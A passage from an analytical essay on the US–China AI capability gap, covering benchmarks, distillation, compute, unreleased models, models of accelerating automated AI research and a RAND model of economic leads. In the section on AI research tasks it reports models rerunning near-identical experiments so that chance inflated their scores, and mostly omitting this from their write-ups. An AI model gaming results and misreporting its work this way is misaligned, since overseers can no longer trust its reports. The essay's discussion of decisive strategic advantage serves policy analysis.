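Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, concluded that the gap "has effectively closed". The best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). That percentage compares ratings on Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. At ratings near 1,500, a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, so people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Two models can have similar Arena ratings and still differ widely on hard tasks, because most of the questions people ask don't need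 a frontier model.

The choice of tests also explains why DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed about V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI found it within a few points of GPT-5.5 on public tests of mathematics and science, where both models score too high to leave much room for a gap. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a largely private test of abstract reasoning, the scores were 46% and 79%.

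Developers can train for public tests more easily than for private ones. In *GLM-5.3*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert writes that many companies buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind, and that good scores directly affect the share price of Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models. He regards buying such data as standard across the industry, so it probably inflates American scores too.

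CAISI is part of the US government, so it is not a neutral party. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, the Commerce Secretary announced through NIST, CAISI's parent agency, that "American AI dominates". But CAISI committed to its tests before it had the results for V4 Pro, so it could not have picked the ones that made the model look bad.

### DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, then a little-known Chinese company, released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had released the first models of this kind in September 2024 without explaining how it trained them. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had been selling o1 for five weeks, at more than twenty times R1's price.

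DeepSeek said the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, and later said the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000. These figures exclude staff, earlier experiments and chip purchases, so they greatly understate what DeepSeek spent to develop R1. Investors were alarmed anyway, and American technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*).

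On Epoch's index, R1 scored 139, between OpenAI's o1-mini (137), from September 2024, and o1 (143), from December. R1 was therefore four months or one month behind, depending on which is the better match. The pseudonymous scaling01 argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that because companies release models at intervals, comparing a Chinese model with the next weaker American one overstates the lag, and comparing it with the next stronger one understates it. scaling01 prefers to draw smooth trend lines through each country's results and measure the distance between them.

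R1 also looked closer to the frontier than it was. OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, a month before R1 appeared, but did not release it until April 2025. o3 scored 147 on Epoch's index.

The gap then widened again. By the end of 2025 no Chinese model had passed o3. The best Chinese score was about 145, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154. The gap had grown from about 3 points when R1 appeared to about 9. Epoch's margin of error for a single model is often 2 or 3 points either way, so the 3-point figure is rather uncertain, but measurement error can't easily explain the whole increase.

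### Another near tie, and another widening

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, repeating the pattern of early 2025. K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated as a turning point. Lambert, more cautious, estimated in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the lag had fallen from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that British and American government testers found a much larger gap in hacking, where K3 could not manage the hardest exploits.

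By early December 2026, American companies had pulled away again on at least one index. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, a score of 47. Its top ten included no Chinese models. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, notes that the gap was 4 points in January.

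Most of that increase is hard to interpret, because Artificial Analysis had meanwhile changed its index to give more weight to private questions and to long, complex tasks. The latest change is more informative. The gap widened from 12 points to 18 in a little over a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. Two months earlier, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, had put the gap at a record low of about 3%.

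| Date | Chinese model | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First to pass GPT-4 | Epoch AI | 14 months |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Epoch AI | 1 to 4 months, or about 3 index points |
| December 2025 | Best available | Epoch AI | About 8 months, or 9 index points |
| March 2026 | Best available | Stanford AI Index | 2.7% of an Arena rating |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | 8 months, or 460 CAISI points |
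| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 6 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Interconnects | 3 to 5 months |
| December 2026 | MiniMax-M4 | Huxiu | 18 Artificial Analysis points |

The lag fell sharply in 2024 and has since fluctuated without a clear trend. China has kept pace with a fast-moving frontier but has not steadily closed in on it. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, a set of personal notes by tomwong001, makes the same observation about a chart of the two countries' best models, where the lines have similar slopes and the Chinese one starts later.

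### What a lag in months leaves out

The difference in ability between two sides can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If ability doubles every T months and the laggard is L months behind, the leader's ability is 2^(L/T) times the laggard's. With a doubling time of seven months, a seven-month lag gives the leader twice the laggard's ability. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of the largely software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the same lag gives the leader nearly four times the laggard's ability.

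| Lag | Ratio if ability doubles every 7 months | Ratio if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4.7 |

A laggard that cut its lag from seven months to four while progress sped up in this way would still be slightly further behind in ability than before. Even if the doubling time stays the same, the absolute difference grows. If the leader's model can do eight-hour tasks and the laggard's can do four-hour tasks, the gap is four hours, and it grows to eight hours after both double once more.

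These results depend on the scale. According to Epoch AI, progress on its index has followed a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, so a constant lag in time over that period means a constant gap in points. But models without the new reasoning methods had improved by only 6 points a year. A seven-month lag meant a gap of 3.5 points at that rate and means a gap of about 8 at the new one.

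Epoch's figures for early 2026 are also hard to reconcile. It found that open models were, on average, four months and 8 points behind the frontier. At the earlier trend of 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Either the frontier was moving faster than that trend, or matching individual models made the lag look shorter than it was.

None of these scales measures national power, and nobody knows how many points on any index it would take to change the odds of winning a war by a tenth. A model that can do tasks twice as long may add little to a country's strength if its rival's model can already do most of the tasks that matter, but a great deal if it is the first that can break into a well-defended network.

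### How a lead leaks

Published research is the oldest way for methods to pass between the two countries. China now contributes as much research as it takes and accounts for 41% of top papers by the Stanford index's count, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Keeping methods secret gives limited protection, because a rival can learn a lot from seeing that something is possible. OpenAI kept its method for training reasoning models secret, but DeepSeek had a comparable model four months after OpenAI's first one appeared. DeepSeek then published its own method, which American companies could also use.

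Open weights give others a finished model rather than an idea. Once the weights are public, the developer can't control what people do with them, as Z.ai acknowledged in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). American companies also release some open models, but they choose how much to give away. OpenAI's open model of August 2025 scored about 140 on Epoch's index, ten points below GPT-5, released the same month. Open weights probably spread ability more within China, where dozens of companies can build on one another's work, than from the United States to China.

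Distillation works on closed models, as long as outsiders can use them. Developers also openly distill their own models, and DeepSeek released several small models trained on R1's answers. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), critics reply that distillation is a normal part of AI development, and that Anthropic has little standing to complain after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

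Anthropic's count measures how much the companies took but not how much it helped them. K3's results suggest a limit to what distillation can teach. K3 did much worse on exploits than on ordinary tasks, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. A model can learn by distillation only from the answers the stronger model gives, and American developers block many requests for help with hacking.

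The movement of staff matters less than it once did. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. Those researchers did not bring knowledge home from American companies, though some of their colleagues may have.

Stealing a model could close the gap faster than anything else, because the thief could use it immediately. There is little public evidence of theft, and most of it concerns secrets other than models. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Knowing how a rival builds its data centres saves time, but much less than having its best model would.

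The best-measured way for a laggard to catch up is to find methods that need less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a fifth of the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years earlier, and R1 scored 139, compared with 126 for GPT-4. Such progress lets a laggard with modest resources reach any given level some time after the leader did. It does not by itself let the laggard overtake the leader, who can apply the same savings to much more compute.

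### Compute and unreleased models

American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones, partly because of American controls on chip exports. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American developer has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times what DeepSeek has. Compute limits how large a model a company can train, how many experiments it can run, and how many customers it can serve.

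More compute in a single training run doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch's rough estimates suggest that xAI used about 33 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, yet Grok 4 scored only 2 points higher. This is one reason to doubt that the American advantage in chips must produce an equally large advantage in ability.

Still, the shortage seems to be hurting Chinese developers. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation. Chinese companies had long offset weaker models with lower prices, but that advantage is shrinking. In the December results, GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 15 points higher.

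The published gaps also leave out models that companies have not released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic said it had no plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, its most capable product. By November, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were openly arguing about withholding models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely.

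Rivals can't distil an unreleased model, and outside testers can't score it. If the best American model is four months ahead of anything on sale, as o3 was when OpenAI announced it, a six-month lag between public models means an actual lag of ten months. With ability doubling every 3.6 months, that raises the leader's advantage from a factor of about 3 to about 7. Chinese companies may also be holding models back, which would reduce the hidden part of the lead, but Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights eleven days after launching it.

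A hidden lead lets the leader bluff, but it adds less to national power than might be expected from its size, at least at first, because customers and the military can't use a model that stays inside a company. The model can still help with the company's own research.

### Adoption

Some scholars think that having the most advanced models matters much less than how widely a country uses AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, and these were not always the countries that invented them. On this view, a seven-month lag is minor because factories, hospitals and ministries take years to adopt a new tool.

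China's approach fits this argument well. Its companies have focused on "good enough" open models, which Chinese businesses, government services and consumer devices now use widely, according to the German broadcaster DW. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, describes the competition as moving from benchmark scores to robotics and manufacturing, where China is strong. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, found that Chinese models on one marketplace cost as little as a seventeenth as much as comparable American ones, and warned that foreign users could come to depend on them. Its report appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

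The evidence that China is ahead in adoption is weaker than the evidence that it is behind at the frontier. Wide use of a model is weak evidence of how much it raises output, and CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in adoption too. The think tank also reported that Chinese models were good enough to help with intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses had kept the military from deploying them widely.

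The argument from adoption is least convincing for hacking. A small team with the best model could find and exploit weaknesses that nobody else knows about, whether or not the rest of the country has adopted AI. In CAISI's July results, Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57% of the possible points on a test of building software exploits, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. If wars come to depend on a few abilities like this one, having the best model matters a great deal even when the lead lasts only months.

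The two governments could therefore look at the same facts and each conclude that it was the declining side. An official in Washington might notice that China was never more than months behind and was filling its factories with robots. An official in Beijing might notice the December rankings, the shortage of chips and the reports of models that no outsider can test. Levy saw the same possibility in Prussia and France before 1870. If both governments did believe they were declining, both would have a motive to act early, and neither would see itself as the side whose promises the other could not trust.

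## AI that speeds up AI research, and what it does to a lead

A lag of a few months matters more if the leader can use those months to speed up its own research. The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. A machine that was better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine, which could build an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

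In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to reach that point would dominate the rest. His answer depended on how long the explosion lasts compared with the usual time gap between competitors. If it takes days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts, and may gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it takes decades, many projects will go through it at the same time.

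### A gradual version of the argument

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought that even a gradual intelligence explosion could leave one project in control. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he accepted his opponents' premise that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects improving steadily. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one of them could gain a decisive advantage.

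Kokotajlo reasoned from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, the lead required shrinks to between three years and about four months, and technology companies often have leads of that length. Leaks and spying would erode the lead, but he expected them to speed up much less than research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

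He later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had treated a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that the laggard lacks, and the laggard discovers 100 a year. The laggard is a year behind. If both sides start finding ideas ten times as fast, the same 100 ideas put the leader only five or six weeks ahead.

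How the lead changes depends on who produces the ideas. If each side keeps its discoveries to itself, the leader's advantage in ideas grows but its lead in time stays the same, just as two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart get farther apart but stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the laggard gets those ideas too, so the leader's advantage in ideas grows only slightly and its lead in time collapses. Kokotajlo concluded that if research is widely spread, a decisive advantage is much less likely than he had argued, though he thought a company doing 30% of the important research might still gain one.

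A reader asked whether the ability to dominate others depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo allowed that it might. If so, a laggard that stays exactly six months behind could still be losing power.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

Faster research does not have to keep getting faster. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson worked out in 2025 when it would, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They imagined AI systems that do all of AI research, from choosing the questions to running the experiments. To isolate the effect of better software, suppose also that the number of chips stays the same. The feedback then has three steps:

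1. Better software gets more research work out of the same chips. If software becomes twice as good, the developer has in effect twice as many automated researchers.
2. The larger workforce makes discoveries faster.
3. The discoveries improve the software, but the easiest ones come first, so each doubling of software quality takes more effort than the last.

The outcome depends on r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. For software to double once, total effort must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Meanwhile, the workforce doing the research has doubled. Each doubling of software quality takes

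2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. If r is greater than 1, this ratio is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is less than 1, better software still helps, but not enough to make up for the growing difficulty, and progress slows down.

In the table, the first doubling takes six months, and the values of r are illustrative.

| Doubling of software quality | Months if r = 1.5 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.75 |
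|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Third | 3.8 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Fourth | 3.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Fifth | 2.4 | 6.0 | 15.1 |
| Total | 19.9 | 30.0 | 50.2 |

With r at 1.5, the model implies infinitely many doublings in about 29 months, so it must break down at some point. Davidson and Houlden added a limit on how good software can become. They also allowed for researchers getting in one another's way when many work in parallel, and for a jump in speed on the day automation arrives. That jump can matter a great deal for a lead even if r is below 1, because the leader gets it first.

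Eth and Davidson thought the empirical evidence suggested that r could be high enough for progress to accelerate. But r is hard to measure because the past data come from years when companies were adding human researchers and chips at the same time, so it is difficult to tell how much progress more researchers alone would have produced.

### What could hold the feedback back

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software does not increase the supply of chips. In a common model of this constraint, research effort is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If software quality doubles while compute stays fixed, effort rises by a factor of only 1.46. With r at 1.5, the next doubling needs 1.59 times as much total effort, so it takes about 8% longer than the last one, even though r is above 1. Under these assumptions, progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1.82.

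Eth and Davidson replied that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can test more ideas. If each doubling of software quality also makes experiments 1.41 times as efficient, the next doubling takes about 7% less time rather than 8% more. But some discoveries may work or show up only in very large training runs, and making small experiments more efficient would not help find those.

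The growing difficulty of finding ideas is already part of r, but it also means that AI must give a company's researchers more and more help just to keep research going at twice the old pace. This is because researchers working at that pace use up the easy ideas twice as fast.

Work that AI cannot do sets another limit. If researchers spend half their time coding and every hour of research needs the same mixture of tasks, infinitely fast coding would only double their output. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over at least 90% of the work. In a discussion Thomas Kwa of METR started about what Anthropic's code output implies, one participant said they tested more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. Companies can reduce the effect of this limit by changing how they work, for instance by running many cheap experiments instead of thinking hard about which one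 to run. Epoch AI has tried to map the limit by listing more than sixty AI research tasks and rating how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5.

### Measurements inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked with Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

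METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measure, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

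*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. That reading is much harder to defend once unreleased models are included.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders have little to check this guess against, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation.

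The main dispute is about compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But companies also use compute for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that if AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for that compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In the formula above, doubling both labour and compute doubles research effort, and compute accounts for 45% of the increase.

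Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used METR's result to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI ability depends on both algorithms and training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If experiments depend equally on labour and compute, researchers must then work four to nine times as fast. Allowing for the easy ideas already used up, Cotra estimated a speedup of roughly ten times. This is close to the twelve times or so that Anthropic's staff informally reported, but Tadepalli's argument would lower Cotra's estimate, because extra compute for experiments would account for some of the progress Cotra attributes to extra labour.

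Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that AI led 26% of the company's research, under human supervision, in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If AI finished that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require AI to speed up much of the work that people still lead.

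Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for accelerated progress, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the company's July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. In November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

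None of this shows that r is above 1. Progress at a steady 1.9 times the old pace would be fast, but not an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examined each step of the feedback loop and found the strongest new evidence at the first, where a moderate improvement in models had produced a large increase in useful research labour. He thought the doubling of progress ruled out the view that a shortage of compute makes extra labour nearly worthless. A shortage could still limit progress later, and he considered an intelligence explosion more likely than before but far from inevitable. Even without an explosion, he expected full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

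### What AI can do without people

METR's time horizons measure AI ability without depending on one company's data. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

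The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. A constant doubling time also does not show whether AI is speeding up AI research. To show that it is, the doubling time would have to keep shrinking, and AI would have to be the cause.

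Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is closer to these tasks than to fixing a program.

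Epoch AI tested whether a model could complete a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two models got 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. The benchmark for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen it or had internet access.

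OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but its method slowed training, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed to find a useful improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which let chance produce better scores, and mostly left this out of their write-ups, so a person would have had to check everything.

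Knowing the human method was evidently not enough to match it, since newer models that probably knew it from their training data also fell short. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* separately tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study presents its two case studies as early evidence, and Epoch's test covered only one invention, so neither can establish how often AI would fail.

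These failures are compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic. METR measured how fast a company improves its models when its researchers choose the ideas, catch the mistakes and hand the rest to AI, while Epoch tested AI without those researchers. AI can double a laboratory's pace without being able to run the laboratory itself. Eth and Davidson's argument depends on AI doing all the research, which it does not yet do.

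### From a company's speed to a country's lead

Faster progress at Anthropic widens the American lead only if Chinese developers can neither automate their own research soon afterwards nor copy the results. Comparing Anthropic with other American companies gives a rough test of how far one company can pull away. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index in October 2026, closer to the frontier than Google had been since February. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. After a year of faster progress at Anthropic, its public models had not pulled away from its rivals'.

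Google may have learned from others, or Anthropic's gains may be mostly in models it has not released. Google may also have sped up, but FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google's documentation for Argon lists the thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

The gap with China has not clearly widened in months either. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity, which is within the range of most earlier estimates of the overall lag. But a lead can stay the same in months while growing in the amount of progress it represents, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. If the whole American frontier moved 1.9 times as fast as before and China stayed six months behind, those six months would contain more than eleven months of progress at the old pace.

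Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have dominated the growth of AI's abilities in recent years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A laggard short of chips could make good use of such methods if it learned of them. But it would probably have more trouble finding them itself, since AI research also depends on compute, which Kaplan called "perhaps the most important resource" for that research.

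Automated research makes the shortage of chips more serious, because the chips have to run the researchers as well as the experiments. DeepSeek has about a thirty-sixth of the compute of a leading American developer, according to an estimate cited by Huxiu. If DeepSeek stole that developer's best model and used it in the same way, it could run about a thirty-sixth as many automated researchers, each with as much compute for experiments as the developer gives its own. DeepSeek would match the developer's current model but improve it more slowly, so it would have to steal again to keep up.

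Companies have some control over how quickly their methods spread. Kokotajlo predicted in 2019 that the leading companies would "go quiet" early in the transition, and Anthropic's redactions are a step in that direction. But in late 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published their pretraining loss over time, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. A rival can use this to see how fast the leader is progressing, but learns much less about the leader's methods.

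### A six-month head start

Suppose both sides advance at the same pace and the laggard is six months behind. If one unit of ability is a month's progress at that pace, the gap is six units. The leader then automates its research and moves three times as fast. Six months later, the laggard does the same. These numbers are illustrative, although a factor of three is at the top of the range Davidson expects without an explosion.

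Besides doing its own research, the laggard can copy the leader. Slow copying closes 5% of the remaining gap each month, and fast copying closes 25%. For simplicity, copying starts the day the leader automates and does not change when the laggard automates. In the lower half of the table, progress keeps accelerating. The leader doubles its speed again after six months, and the laggard does so six months after that.

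| | No copying | Slow copying | Fast copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap when the leader automates | 6 units | 6 units | 6 units |
| Gap when the laggard automates, six months later | 18 units | 15.0 units | 7.6 units |
| **If neither side speeds up again** | | | |
| Gap after a year | 18 units | 11.0 units | 1.4 units |
| Lag after a year | 6 months | 3.7 months | 0.5 months |
| **If the leader doubles its speed after six months** | | | |
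| Gap after a year | 36 units | 26.9 units | 11.2 units |
| Lag after a year | 6 months | 4.5 months | 1.9 months |

Without copying, the head start triples the gap in ability. When the laggard automates its own research, the gap stops growing but does not shrink, and if progress keeps accelerating, the gap continues to grow. The laggard is never more than six months behind in time.

Copying reduces a lead in proportion to its size, because a laggard that is further behind has more to copy. While the leader's research outpaces the laggard's own by two units a month, fast copying keeps the gap below eight units even if the laggard never automates, but slow copying would let it approach 40. To hold the gap at six units from the first day, the laggard would have to copy a third of it every month.

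The realistic rate depends on what the leader keeps to itself. If the leader uses its best automated researchers only in its own laboratory, rivals can distil only what it sells, and copying may slow just when automation makes the leader faster.

In the fast-copying column, the shift in power also reverses halfway through the year, if power follows ability and neither side speeds up again. For the first six months the leader is gaining power relative to the laggard, so the laggard has reason to doubt the leader's promises. After that the laggard gains ground every month, and the leader has reason to worry about the future. If progress keeps accelerating, the laggard keeps losing power relative to the leader even though its lag has fallen from six months to less than two, so an official who tracked only the lag would wrongly think the laggard was catching up.

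## A RAND model of when an AI lead shrinks and when it grows

Faster research is only one way for a lead to widen. A country with better AI can also use it more widely, learn from using it, and spend the extra income on chips. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, combined these effects in a model of two competing economies. His paper, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), examines when an early lead in AGI fades and when it reinforces itself.

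Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that the economy itself keeps widening, so that nothing the laggard can realistically do will restore the balance in time. A country with this advantage may still be unable to impose its will on others, so it may not have a decisive strategic advantage. In the simulations, Sytsma counts any lead that feedback is enlarging as a decisive economic advantage, even if the lead is still small.

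### Four gaps

The model has a leader and a "follower", which is the laggard, and tracks four gaps between them:

- Technology (x) is how productive each unit of labour is, whether a person or an AI system supplies it.
- Deployment (z) is how much AI labour each economy puts to work per person.
- Hardware (h) is the capacity to run AI, including chips, data centres and electricity.
- Capital (k) is everything else that helps people produce, such as buildings and ordinary machines.

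Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the laggard's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.5 means the leader has 1.65 times as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gap in income per person, y, is a weighted sum:

y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z)

Here α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If investment responds quickly, the capital and income gaps both soon equal x + z. If investment responds slowly, the capital gap moves only 7% to 12% of the remaining distance toward x + z each year.

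The leader begins with a temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware. Once that has faded, and as long as the leader has enough hardware, three equations govern what happens:

yearly change in x = λx·x + β·z

yearly change in z = λz·z + ρ·x

yearly change in h = λh·h + μ·y

Each λ (lambda) is the effect of a gap on its own growth. A negative λ means copying and catch-up investment close the gap. At −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. The other symbols measure how one gap affects another. β (beta) is how strongly experience of using AI improves a side's technology, ρ (rho) is how strongly better technology encourages wider use, and μ (mu) is how much of any extra income goes into hardware.

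If the leader's deployment gap exceeds its hardware gap, the model treats the leader as short of hardware. A further term, −τ(z − h), then slows the growth of the deployment gap, and learning depends on h instead of z. This rule is weak because it compares gaps rather than amounts. If both sides had twice the chips they needed, the hardware gap would be zero, so the model would still treat any lead in deployment as limited by hardware.

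### Three ways for a lead to grow

The first is self-improving AI, which Sytsma represents with a positive λx. The technology gap then grows faster as it gets bigger, and the lead widens even if deployment and hardware add nothing.

The second route needs no self-improvement. Wider use of AI provides experience that improves the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. If there is enough hardware, this loop overcomes the natural closing of the gaps when

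βρ > λx·λz

Suppose λx is −0.15 and λz is −0.2, so their product is 0.03. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead shrinks. If both are 0.2, their product is 0.04 and it grows. The table adds a third case and shows the ratio of the leader's income per person to the laggard's. In all three cases, investment is fast and the leader starts at 1.65 times the laggard's level in both technology and deployment.

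| Years after the head start | β and ρ both 0.1 | β and ρ both 0.2 | β and ρ both 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 34 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 5.4 | About 250,000 |

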